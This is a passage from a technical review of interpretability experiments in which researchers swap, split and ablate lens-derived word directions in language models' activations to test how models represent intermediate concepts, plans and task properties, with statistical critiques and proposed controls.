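At the best layer, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, and the new country's capital in 98%. Random edits never succeeded. Copying the whole activation from a prompt about a city in the other state or country did about as well, so the swap had transferred nearly everything at that position that affected the answer. Swapping the atoms for the cities, for example *Dallas* for *Oakland*, worked in only 65% of state pairs and 85% of country pairs. Editing the unstated concept therefore controlled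 the answer better than editing the city named in the prompt.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 70% for Sonnet, because Zahedi and colleagues used a fourfold strength, a single phrasing and only questions the model could answer, and they report the best layer. Choosing the layer after seeing the results probably did not inflate the rates much. In a related experiment with the same model, choosing the layer on half of the pairs and scoring it on the other half changed the results by at most five percentage points.

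Similar edits work in models that take images as well as text. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), replacing the initial concept of a multi-step question could redirect the final answer, and replacing the intermediate concept too gave better control. This suggests that some of the old intermediate concept survives when only the initial one changes. A swap removes one concept and adds another. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which builds directions for words of more than one token, compares the two operations and reports that doing both gave the highest rate of clean swaps in each of the five models tested.

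### Does the intermediate's atom already contain the answer?

A successful swap doesn't necessarily mean that the model took two steps, because the *ant* atom may overlap with the *6* atom and push the model directly towards answering 6.

An invented example shows what this objection predicts. Every atom has a length of one, *spider* overlaps with *8* by 0.1, *ant* overlaps with *6* by 0.1, and there are no other overlaps. An activation that contains only two units of *spider* gives *8* a reading of 0.2 and *6* a reading of 0, although the model hasn't computed any number yet. Swapping *spider* for *ant* changes these readings to 0 for *8* and 0.2 for *6*. Swapping *8* for *6* directly gives the same two readings. If the overlap alone explained the effect of swapping *spider* for *ant*, both swaps should start to take effect at the same depth.

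Gurnee and colleagues took the trials that had succeeded in Sonnet 4.5, applied each of the two swaps over different ranges of layers, and measured how much each raised the log-probability of the new answer. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. They concluded that the model represents and uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

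Nanda considers a subtler form of the objection in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited reviews. His example asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might hold a general direction for Frenchness, and its directions for words might be approximate sums:

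*France* ≈ Frenchness + "is a country"
*Paris* ≈ Frenchness + "is a capital"

The model could then compute in parallel that champagne is French and that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two results would give *Paris* without a step from *France* to *Paris*.

Suppose the same pattern holds for China. The parts for "is a country" and "is a capital" cancel when one word replaces another of the same kind:

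*China* − *France* ≈ Chineseness − Frenchness ≈ *Beijing* − *Paris*

Swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would therefore push the activation in the same direction. Nanda argues that the two swaps should then be about equally effective, but the intermediate swap was clearly more effective in Sonnet's middle layers. He considers the depth result good evidence against both forms of the objection.

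The depth result is strong evidence against the explanation that the atoms simply overlap. It is weaker evidence against the parallel account, because two edits in the same direction can differ in size. If a middle layer contains more *France* than *Paris*, swapping the countries makes a larger edit along the shared direction and could take effect earlier for that reason alone. Comparing edits of equal size would settle this.

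The 17% is also a median over successful trials in one model. It could reflect a mixture of prompts, some that need two steps and others whose intermediate and answer share a common association. Nanda's results suggest that such a mixture exists. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated the test on Qwen 3.6 27B and measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the intermediate at first seemed to have a weak effect, but Nanda reports that swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate". He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like *France* and *Paris*. On such prompts, a successful swap of the intermediate is poor evidence that the model computes the answer in two steps.

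The Dallas experiment also tests the overlap explanation. *Texas* is readable at the last token of the prompt too, from layer 23 onward. If the *California* atom contained enough *Sacramento* to decide the answer, swapping *Texas* for *California* there should also produce *Sacramento*, but the model answered *California*. Over all pairs, swaps at the last token gave the new capital in at most 8% of American cases and 22% of the others, so overlap is an unlikely explanation for the rates of 92% and 98% at the city's own token. As a related precaution, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* excludes the answer's tokens when it selects the directions to replace, which keeps the answer's own atom out of the edit but can't remove its overlap with the atoms that remain.

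Even when the swap does not itself introduce the answer, it might not reveal the route the model takes without intervention. At the last token of the American prompts, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of cases, as expected if the model first identifies the state and then its capital. For the other countries, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues note that a memorized link from the city straight to the capital would produce this pattern. Yet swapping the country redirected 98% of those answers. The model can evidently use the country to find the capital when the country's coordinate changes, but it may not need to when the city already leads to the answer.

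Arithmetic is better for showing a sequence of steps, because the model is less likely to get the result from a memorized association. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has two unspoken intermediates, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens readout in roughly the first third of the model. They then rose together until about layer 71 on the scale from 0 to 100, where they separated and 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

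This order is only a readout, but activation patching experiments found that the same depths mattered causally for the calculation. Nanda finds this persuasive because the same bands of layers appear when the vectors come from average differences in activations instead of the J-lens. He and his colleagues could not reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen, which he says may be because they made an error or because the model is less capable.

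### A planned rhyme and a choice between strategies

The unspoken concept can also be a word the model plans to write. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and had it complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed *fight*, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After they swapped *fight* for *light*, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which suggests that the model chooses earlier words to fit the planned ending. However, *morning* and *light* often occur together, so their atoms might overlap. Nanda and his colleagues also failed to reproduce the poetry result in Qwen, with the same caveats as for arithmetic.

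Another prompt shows the model a series of choices between A and B that ends in A, and tells it that the latest outcome made it happy or sad. The model is asked to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt mentions both strategies, but at its final period the J-lens showed words such as *repeat* when the outcome was happy and *switch* when it was sad. Gurnee and colleagues replaced each prompt's strategy directions with the other's. The model then answered B instead of A to the happy prompt, and A instead of B to the sad one.

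It is hard to see how the swap itself could insert this answer, because switching means B only when the last choice was A, and the ordinary meaning of *switch* favours neither letter. Histories that end in B would test this, since the same strategy swap should then have the opposite effect on the letter. Nanda finds this example particularly compelling and has no good alternative explanation for it. Gurnee and colleagues give one more single-prompt example, in which swapping English atoms changes the antonym the model gives in Chinese.

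### One swap under many questions

The two-step swaps show that one later computation can use an atom's coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether several computations use the same coordinate. They prompted the model for different facts about one concept, such as France's capital, most common language and continent. They exchanged the *France* and *China* atoms at every position across a band of middle layers, using the same edit for every question. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

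Here the prompt does state the original concept. The test is harder because the replacement has to work for every question, and the researchers can't tailor the edit to the particular fact the model must retrieve.

The full experiment covered four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four concepts. Four concepts give twelve ordered pairs of an original and a replacement, so the sixteen questions produced 192 trials. The answer that fits the replacement came first in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

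Success rates differed widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between numbers in none of 48. Swaps between months and between animals succeeded in 34 of 96 trials combined, with months doing better. Without the countries, the overall success rate is 34 of 144, or about 24%. The results are strong evidence that the model uses the same country atoms for different questions, but much weaker evidence that it does this for other kinds of concept.

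Even the country results don't show whether the model works in two steps. On Nanda's parallel account, replacing Frenchness with Chineseness would also redirect all of these answers, because Chineseness combined with "is a capital" would give *Beijing* and combined with "is a language" would give *Chinese*. The experiment is evidence that the model can use a shared representation to answer many questions, whether later layers use it to look up facts or simply add it to the type of answer required.

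The trials also do not test whether the edit is specific to France, because every prompt is about the concept being replaced. *JLence*, a small independent reproduction on a personal computer, includes a check for this. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b-it, swapping *France* for *China* changed the answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency together. When the prompt was about Germany instead, the same edit did not change Qwen2.5-7B's answer, and *Beijing* had a probability of only about 0.005. Gemma's answer, however, changed from *Berlin*, with a probability of 0.58, to *Beijing*, with 0.72. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also failed this check.

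This probably happens because the atoms of European countries overlap. An activation about Germany then has a positive reading for *France*, and the edit converts that part into *China*. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, too few to estimate how often this happens, and the Claude models may separate countries better. But it shows that an edit can pass the test under four different questions while acting on something broader than its label.

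### Why some concepts swap and others do not

When a swap failed in the 192 trials, the model usually kept the correct answer for the original concept. The answer that fitted the replacement had often risen but still ranked lower. The edit apparently moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which also explains why doubling its strength helped. Zahedi and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in one-step questions about countries and products. Their swaps changed the activation by only 1% to 5% of its length, and when a swap failed, Gemma kept its original answer instead of giving another wrong one.

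Gurnee and colleagues found that a measurement taken before the edit predicts the outcome well. A concept's workspace loading is the average cosine similarity between its atom and the activation in an undisturbed run:

loading of s = average of ⟨h, v_s⟩ / (‖h‖ ‖v_s‖)

The average covers the positions of the concept's word and the position where the model answers. Countries had the highest loading and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped worst.

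The swap itself partly explains this relation, because a weakly present source produces a small edit, even at double strength. The edits in the number trials barely changed the activation along the number atoms, so those trials don't show that the number atoms have no effect. A fairer test would use edits of the same fixed size for countries and numbers.

The low loading still needs an explanation, since the number word is in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may process small integers outside the J-space, in computations that don't use this shared set of directions. Or it may have a shared representation of each number that the atoms for the number tokens don't match.

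The arithmetic examples rule out the broadest version of the first explanation. The J-lens showed 21 and 42 in the right order in Opus 4.5, so numbers can appear in the J-space. But the model had to compute those numbers and then reuse them, and it may handle a simple relation to a number word in the prompt differently.

Atoms clearly missed a concept in one experiment, though it used ordinary words instead of numbers. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for antonyms and French translations. J-lens swaps succeeded in at most 7% of pairs, while copying the whole activation at the word's position from a prompt with the other word succeeded in 80% of antonym pairs and 88% of translation pairs. The model therefore used information at that position that the swap did not carry over.

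The readings from the same experiment suggest that the atoms are the problem. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second among all words from layer 1 onward. At layer 4, it ranked the antonym and translation words only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, with correlations of 0.45 for the antonym words and 0.71 for the translation words. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in the J-lens, which keeps the effects a word has consistently across contexts. A country's name has much the same effect in every context, whereas the effect of *flat*, which has 24 senses, varies.

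The context can settle which sense applies, but it may do so too late for a swap to work. The J-lens first ranked *comfortable* among its top five words at layer 23, after the relevant information had already passed from that position to later tokens. Swapping it for *unfold* never produced *fold*. Exchanging *undue* and *rural* at fourfold strength changed the answer from *due* to *urban*, but only in layers 18 to 20, after both words had become readable and before their information had passed to later tokens. This was the only one of the 100 antonym pairs for which the swap worked.

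Number words could have the same problem, since *one* and *two* occur in counts, dates, rankings and set phrases. The copying test wouldn't settle this for numbers, because it transfers everything at the position and so should succeed whether the model has a shared representation of numbers or a separate one for each kind of question. A better test would derive a direction for each number from the model's activations, without using the vocabulary, and apply the same swap under all four number questions. If one direction per number redirected all four answers, a shared representation would exist and the atoms would have missed it. If each question needed its own direction, the model would probably be using separate computations for small numbers.

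## Splitting a concept into its word part and the rest

Swapping *spider* for *ant* shows that these two atoms are enough to change the model's answer. Other directions for the same concepts might work just as well, so the swap doesn't show that atoms are special. For instance, a researcher could average the model's activations over many prompts about spiders and many about ants, then swap along those averages. In his invited commentary on Gurnee and colleagues' work, Nanda sees nothing canonical about the J-lens and expects that sparse autoencoders or trained probes could reach the same working memory.

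Gurnee and colleagues tested this by deriving a vector for each concept without the lens. They split each vector into its word part and the remainder, then swapped along each part separately. If atoms have no special role, swapping along the remainder should also redirect the model, especially since the remainder is much larger than the word part.

### Two versions of the test

For the first version, they gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt such as "Tell me about France" and recorded the activation just before the reply. From this they subtracted the average over 100 other concepts, which removes what all such prompts have in common. Gradient pursuit then approximated the result, x, with 16 atoms at non-negative weights:

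x = p + r

Here p is the word part and r is the remainder. If the weights are fully optimized, r is orthogonal to every atom that has a positive weight, so the squared lengths add up:

‖x‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖r‖²

The word part's share of the variance is ‖p‖² / ‖x‖². Its median was only 6% to 7% across concepts and middle layers.

The other 93% is not necessarily a second, wordless representation of France, because the vector comes from a single prompt and also contains anything else that sets this prompt apart, such as information about how the model will begin its reply. Part of the 6% to 7% may also be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would explain about 6% of any vector in a space of 4,000 dimensions, or 3% in 8,000 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a random baseline when they measured the atoms' share of whole activations, but they don't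 mention doing so for this figure.

They used these vectors in the task where the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The replacement item came from the same category and had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. All edits had the same size, and a trial succeeded if the replacement reached the top five. Injecting the two parts into the user's message and asking the model what it detected gave a similar result.

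The second version used two-step questions with an unstated intermediate. For each intermediate, Gurnee and colleagues collected prompts that imply it through different cues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the activations over these prompts and subtracted the average over all intermediates to get a vector they call a probe. Gradient pursuit with 25 atoms typically explained 10% to 15% of a probe's variance. They then swapped the parts of two probes, such as China and France, in 90 two-step prompts. A trial succeeded only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely next token.

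| Swap along | Naming task: replacement in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw atoms | 88% | 60% |
| Word part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with word coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

If each two-step prompt supplied one trial, the 95% confidence intervals are about 51% to 71% for the word part, 20% to 38% for the remainder, and 2% to 12% for the remainder with the clamp. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

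### Why the naming result is weak evidence

The naming result largely follows from how the split works. To first order, adding a vector δ changes the average score of a word w by ⟨v_w, δ⟩. Suppose the replacement is rugby, and the *rugby* atom is among the 16 atoms of its word part. The remainder is then orthogonal to this atom:

⟨v_rugby, r⟩ = 0 and ⟨v_rugby, p⟩ = ⟨v_rugby, x⟩

The concept vector's first-order effect on the score of *rugby* comes entirely from its word part, but that score is what the naming task measures.

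This holds only to first order, so the prediction could still have failed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests similar predictions on 19 open models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding an atom at about half the model's depth made the atom's word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the 300 words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, this worked for only 52% of the words at that depth, but for 98.7% at 73% of the model's depth.

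The inner product of two atoms also predicted how a push along one would affect the other's word. The average rank correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.04 or less after shuffling the words. An edit orthogonal to the *rugby* atom should therefore do little to make the model say *rugby*, even if the edit contains much information about the sport.

The clamp adds little evidence in this task because it covers every layer. Near the top of the stack, the *rugby* atom is almost the same as the word's row in the unembedding matrix, so clamping its coordinate there keeps the score of *rugby* close to its original value. The replacement started outside the top ten, so it could hardly reach the top five. The success rate would probably have fallen to zero whether or not the remainder normally acts through the atoms.

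The two-step questions mostly avoid this problem. If the researchers replace China with France, they split and clamp the atoms associated with those countries but measure the score of *Paris*. The problem would remain if *Paris* were one of the 25 atoms in France's word part, because the word part would insert the answer directly, the remainder would be orthogonal to it, and the clamp would hold it down.

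Averaging over different questions makes this less likely, because they don't all share an answer, but a strongly associated word could remain after averaging. Raw atoms for the intermediates succeeded about as often as the word part, so the word part's 61% probably doesn't depend on inserting answers. The remainder's 28% and 6% could still be too low for this reason. Removing the answer's atom from both parts and leaving it out of the clamp would resolve the question.

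### What the clamp shows about the remainder

The remainder's success rate of 28% on two-step questions is too high to ignore. Gurnee and colleagues argue that even this effect passes through the atoms. Their inference has four steps:

1. Swapping the remainders sometimes produces the answer for the replacement, so the remainder can contain enough information to redirect the model.
2. Later layers might use the remainder directly to find the answer. Alternatively, they might recognize the new concept from it and write that concept's atoms into the residual stream, from which other layers then find the answer.
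3. Clamping the word coordinates blocks the route through the atoms and leaves the direct one open.
4. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so roughly four-fifths of the successes depended on a change in the clamped coordinates.

The result shows that most of these successes needed the word coordinates to change. The remainder may still have had more than a negligible direct effect, because a trial counts as a success only if the new answer comes first.

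Suppose *Beijing* leads *Paris* by 4 units of log-probability. Swapping the remainder shifts the gap toward *Paris* by 3 units directly and by another 2 through the atoms, so the answer changes to *Paris*. With the clamp, only the direct 3 units remain, and the model still answers *Beijing*. The swap now counts as a failure, even though more than half of its effect was direct. Measuring the change in log-probability with and without the clamp would show the size of the direct effect. Gurnee and colleagues used this measure when they compared swaps at different depths.

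The clamp can also erase part of the edit. The remainder is orthogonal to the chosen atoms only at the layer where the researchers split the vector. Each layer has its own atoms, and whatever the edit adds at one layer persists in the residual stream at the next, where it can overlap with that layer's atoms. Clamping there removes the overlap, even though the model has written nothing new. A useful comparison would be to clamp the atoms of an unrelated concept, which would show how much the procedure lowers the success rate in general.

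Neither problem is likely to explain the whole drop from 28% to 6%. The drop is good evidence that the model often converts information in the remainder into word coordinates before using it. Showing that the remainder works only in this way would require the additional measurements.

### Effect per unit of length

In the naming task, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all edits to the same size. This favours the word part. With 6.5% of the variance, it has only about 25% of the concept vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. Bringing both to the length of the whole vector multiplies them by

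1/√0.065 ≈ 3.9 for the word part and 1/√0.935 ≈ 1.03 for the remainder

The description of the experiment doesn't specify the common size, but regardless of its value, the rescaling enlarged the word part about 3.8 times as much as the remainder.

The success rates of 59% and 5% compare the effects of equal lengths. In an ordinary run, a part's influence also depends on its length. If g_p and g_r are the effects of the word part and the remainder on the new answer's score, per unit of length, the two parts contribute roughly 0.25 g_p and 0.97 g_r at their natural lengths. If g_p is ten times g_r, the word part supplies about 72% of the total effect. If g_p is three times g_r, the word part supplies about 44%, less than the remainder.

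The ratio of g_p to g_r can't be calculated from the success rates, which record only how often an edit passed a threshold. Dividing the word part's effect by 3.9 wouldn't work either because, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out, later normalization turns a push into a change of angle, which does not grow in proportion to the push.

The rescaling objection matters less for the remainder's poor result. If the common length was close to that of the whole concept vector, the remainder was tested at nearly its natural length and still succeeded in only 5% of trials. But the experiment doesn't show how often the word part would succeed at a quarter of that length.

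Gurnee and colleagues don't mention any rescaling for the two-step questions. The way a coordinate swap works gives some reason to think they compared the parts at their natural sizes. Multiplying both swapped vectors by the same number divides their coordinates by that number, so the edit stays the same. The edit's size depends on how much of the two vectors the activation already contains. If the activation contains the China probe at its usual strength, swapping along either part exchanges that part at about its natural size. With 10% to 15% of the variance in the word part, the edit along the remainder would then be about 2.4 to 3 times as long as the edit along the word part.

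On this reading, the word part succeeded more than twice as often with a much smaller edit, so the two-step result is considerably stronger than the naming result. But if Gurnee and colleagues did rescale the edits, the comparison is again of effect per unit of length. Testing each part at several sizes, including its natural one, would remove the ambiguity.

This affects a broader claim in Anthropic's public summary, that J-space patterns causally mediate the model's performance "despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations". A comparison at equal size can't support the "despite" part of this claim, because it removes the difference in magnitude. The two-step result can support it only if the edits kept their natural sizes.

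Another analysis by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the remainders matter a lot at their natural size. For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", they traced influence on Sonnet 4.5's answer backwards through the layers, holding attention patterns and normalization factors fixed. They treated each selected atom as a node and the remainder at each position and layer as another node. Most of the influence on the answer passed through the remainder nodes.

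Swapping the coordinates of *4* or *17* also had essentially no effect on the answer, and the researchers concluded that the model performs the first addition outside the J-space. The leftover nodes contain everything the selected atoms miss, including grammar and bookkeeping, so the analysis is consistent with the two-step result. It shows that atoms can control an intermediate result while most of the computation happens outside them.

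### Does the selection favour influential directions?

Even at natural size, the split might favour the atoms because of how the lens constructs them. The average Jacobian J_ℓ maps certain input directions b_i to response directions a_i in the final vector, with strengths σ_i. Ostrow and colleagues use this to write each atom as a weighted sum:

v_w = Σ_i σ_i ⟨a_i, u_w⟩ b_i

Input directions with a large σ_i have a strong, consistent effect on the output and get a large weight in any atom whose word matches that effect. Directions with σ_i near zero barely appear in any atom. A sum of atoms therefore tends to consist of influential directions, and the remainder keeps more of the directions that have little average effect.

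Influence alone can't explain the two-step result. An arbitrary strong push might stop the model from answering *Beijing*, but it would rarely make *Paris* the top answer, so the word part must contain information about the replacement. But the remainder may contain the same information in less influential directions. In that case, the split would have separated the concept vector's more influential directions from its less influential ones, and the success of the word part would not show that the model represents concepts in terms of words.

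The most informative control would use an equally small part from another dictionary. A researcher could decompose the same probes into sparse-autoencoder directions, add directions until they explain 10% to 15% of the variance, and swap along that part. Matching the share of variance is better than matching the number of directions, because an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations and might explain more variance with 25 directions than the J-lens does.

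If this part also succeeded in about 60% of trials, the atoms would be one of several compact descriptions that work. If it did no better than the remainder, the case that the atoms are special would be much stronger. Some of the autoencoder's directions will align with atoms, so the researcher should also repeat the test without those directions.

Gurnee and colleagues already used suitable dictionaries for the stricter controls in one of their ablation experiments. One contains the half of the autoencoder directions whose J-lens readouts were least peaked, and another contains activations from unrelated text with the components along their top 16 atoms removed. They describe no such control for either splitting experiment.

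Random directions are a simpler alternative. They are a lenient control for interventions, but can be a demanding one for testing what classifiers can read from activations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) compares the word part of activations with a matched random subspace to test whether classifiers can read a concept's role in a sentence. The random subspace gave better results than the word part with each type of nonlinear classifier.

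According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), this leniency arises because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the directions that encode the model's features, so an edit of the same length along it disturbs the output less. The paper proposes matching edits by their impact. The experimenter compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without each edit, then adjusts the length of the control edit until it changes them as much, on average, as the edit under test.

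The same procedure could be used on the remainder or on a part from another dictionary. If the word part still produced the right answer more often at equal impact, its advantage would come from its content, not just from the model's greater sensitivity to those directions.

These controls would also be useful in a second model. The experiments Nanda lists in his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B don't include the split. Ordinary atom swaps had only a weak positive effect on the naming task in that model, so comparing the parts would require enough successful swaps on the two-step questions.

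## Information that can be read but is not used

When swapping an atom changes a model's answer, the edited coordinates matter for that task. If the model performs a different task on the same text, the atom may be just as readable but have no effect on the result. Researchers have long faced this problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the model uses the information when generating text. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

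In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They split the model's activations into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6% of cases, and removing the same number of random features changed it in 1%.

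J-lens atoms should be better than a probe's weights at identifying information the model uses, but an atom that affects the output on average may still not matter for a particular task.

### One passage, four kinds of task

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short prose passages whose language is obvious but never stated. They set four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and detecting a sentence in another language. They then swapped the atom for the true language with the atom for another language at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

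| Task | Without the swap | After swapping *Spanish* for *French* |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (it does, to French) | Yes | Yes |

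Eight passages showed the same pattern. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task, so the readouts alone did not show which tasks depended on the word. The swap changed the named language and the inferred answers on essentially every trial, but had little effect on continuation and detection.

Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article about the technique, interprets this as a sign that the same knowledge reaches the output through at least two pathways. On this reading, the swap interferes with the pathway behind reports and reasoning but does not affect routine text processing.

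With only eight passages, the true rate at which the swap changes continuations could be as high as about 31%, even if it had changed none of the eight. But the swap changed nearly all the reports on the same passages, so the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where the researchers applied the swap

The choice of positions limits the conclusion more than the number of passages does. The question presumably comes after the passage, because otherwise its tokens could not encode the passage's language. Editing the question's tokens therefore doesn't change the activations on the passage, including any *Spanish* coordinates there. When the model continues the passage, it can attend directly to the passage's tokens for each new word, so it might use the *Spanish* atom there and still write Spanish after the swap.

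In the Dallas experiment, swapping *Texas* reliably redirected Gemma's answer only at the city's own token. Zahedi and colleagues also copied whole activations from the same question about Oakland, one position and layer at a time. Copying at the city's token changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying at the last token changed it only from layer 25 onward.

An edit can therefore fail because it comes before the relevant information reaches a position or after that information has moved elsewhere. But some edits fail for another reason. From layer 25 onward, the activation at the last token determines the answer, yet swapping *Texas* there rarely produces the new state's capital. *Texas* can be read from that activation, but the model doesn't use it to find the capital.

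Another weakness of the detection task is that swapping the coordinates at every position keeps the passage and the inserted sentence different. Suppose the *Spanish* and *French* coordinates are 2 and 0 on the passage, and 0 and 2 on the inserted French sentence. After the swap, they would be 0 and 2 on the passage, and 2 and 0 on the sentence. A model that compared these coordinates would still report a change of language. A better test would replace *French* with *Spanish* only at the inserted sentence, so that its coordinates match those of the passage.

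The Spanish experiment is good evidence that the model's reports and inferences depend on the language coordinates at the question's tokens, and that its continuation of the passage does not. Showing that the model can continue the passage without using the *Spanish* atom anywhere would require editing every position, including those of the words it generates.

### A character count that appears on demand

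Gurnee and colleagues did edit every position in an experiment on line width. A model must track how many characters the current line contains to continue text wrapped at a fixed width. They gave the model short passages of this kind and asked it to continue the text, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count. They swapped the atoms for the numbers 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69.

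In one example, the model continued the text and broke the line at about the right width. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and the swap did not move the line break. When the model had to give the count, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number. The swap changed its answer from F to S.

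Across eleven passages, numbers were almost absent from the readouts when the model continued the text, moderately common when it had to state the count, and most common when it had to give the letter. The answers to both questions reliably changed to match the swap.

The swap was not exact. It should have changed 46 to 66, not 65, and the letter S would fit any number in the sixties or seventies. The readouts of line width are imprecise too. In a separate test, where Opus 4.5 had to track the width without stating it, the top-ranked numbers in its readouts matched the true width only 14% to 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

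Even so, number atoms worked much better here than in the earlier swaps between number words, where they were barely present. In this test the model had to compute the number, and the atoms were readable at many positions.

The number atoms may have been absent during continuation. If so, the swap changed almost nothing, and the unchanged line break doesn't show how line breaking would respond to those atoms if they were present. Adding a fixed amount of the atom for a number in the sixties would test this.

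The empty readout is more informative. The model broke lines at about the right width, so it must have represented the line's length in a form the lens did not show. In the Spanish passage, by contrast, the atom was readable during continuation, but changing it at the question had no effect.

### Properties the model uses without naming them

Other properties of a text also appear in the readouts only when the model has to name them. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after each of two questions. One asked for the next word, which required the model to use a property of the text, and the other asked it to name that property.

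In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. The model predicted "unacceptable", but *adjective* did not appear in the readouts. When the model was asked for the part of speech, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the passage. A passage about past events gave a similar result for *past*, as did examples involving dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. For instance, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions.

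The researchers then tested whether an instruction could make a property's name appear in the readouts without changing the rest of the model's representation of the text. They told the model to imagine that a JavaScript function was Python code, that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. Each category had 24 examples.

At the tokens of the text, they measured the activation of the atoms that name the imagined property. They also measured a probe for the property itself, built from real examples with and without it:

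probe = (average activation with the property − average activation without it) − word part

The word part came from a sparse decomposition into 25 atoms. The instruction typically raised the readings of the named property by several standard deviations, but the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations but raised the name's reading only in some categories. For example, a real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while *past* stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

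The probe barely responded to the instruction, which is not surprising. Real Python code and real JavaScript contain different tokens, and the probe may mostly respond to such surface differences. Telling the model to imagine Python doesn't change the tokens it reads. The researchers had also removed the part of the probe that lies along atoms, which is probably the part an instruction would affect most.

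The result for real sentences is more informative because it shows that a property can be clearly present in the activations while its name is hard to find with the lens. But the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the direction the probe measures. The evidence that the model uses these properties is that its next-word predictions fitted the text even when the property's name was absent.

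Interventions have shown that a vector can control a model's behaviour even when a lens can't read the relevant information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which represent a task and make a model perform it when added to its activations. Some of these vectors worked even though the logit lens could not decode the task-relevant information. In 93% of such cases, the tuned lens could not decode it either. In five of ten cases tested, a small nonlinear classifier decoded information that the lens could not. The J-lens might also read some of this information, since it often works at depths where the logit lens fails.

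### One word with different uses at different depths

Whether a model uses a word can also depend on the layer. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test to the Anthropic team that builds on a method from experimental psychology. In that method, deliberately avoiding a suggested response counts as a sign of conscious processing, because people can give that response unconsciously.

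Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence does not describe. They kept 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when naming it and at most 0.15 when avoiding it. They then ablated the concept's atom in one of two bands of layers, numbered from 0 to 100 by depth:

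| Layers ablated | Effect when the model should name France | Effect when the model should avoid France |
|---|---|---|
| 38 to 54 | Little change | About five times as many failures to avoid it |
| 75 to 92 | Less likely to say France | Even less likely to say France |

The late-layer result largely follows from the definition of an atom. Near the output, the *France* atom is similar to the direction that produces the word, so removing it should make the model less likely to output *France* in either task.

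The early result goes against this prediction. When the model had to avoid France, removing the *France* atom made it more likely to output "France". The circularity in the lens's definition can't explain this result.

A plausible explanation is that the model uses the early atom to identify which country it must avoid. Without the atom, the model has less information about which answer to suppress, while the croissants and the Louvre still point towards France. Suppressing another concept from the same category equally strongly raised the failure rate only slightly, so general damage probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

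The fivefold increase starts from a low baseline. If the model failed 3% of the time before the ablation, for example, it would fail 15% of the time afterward and still avoid the concept in most cases.

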